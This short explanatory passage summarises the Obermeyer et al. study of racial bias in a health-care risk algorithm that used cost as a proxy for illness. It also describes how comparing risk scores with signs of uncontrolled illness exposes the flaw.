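An outcome that is available for everyone can still be the wrong one to use. American health systems use algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm that predicted health care costs as a stand-in for illness.

Because of unequal access to care, less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

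Filling in missing outcomes would not have corrected this error, because the algorithm predicted cost, and even perfect predictions of cost would have given too low a priority to patients who were ill but received little care. Obermeyer and colleagues detected the problem by comparing risk scores with signs of uncontrolled illness. A health system could make the same comparison on a random sample of its own patients before using costs to decide who gets help.
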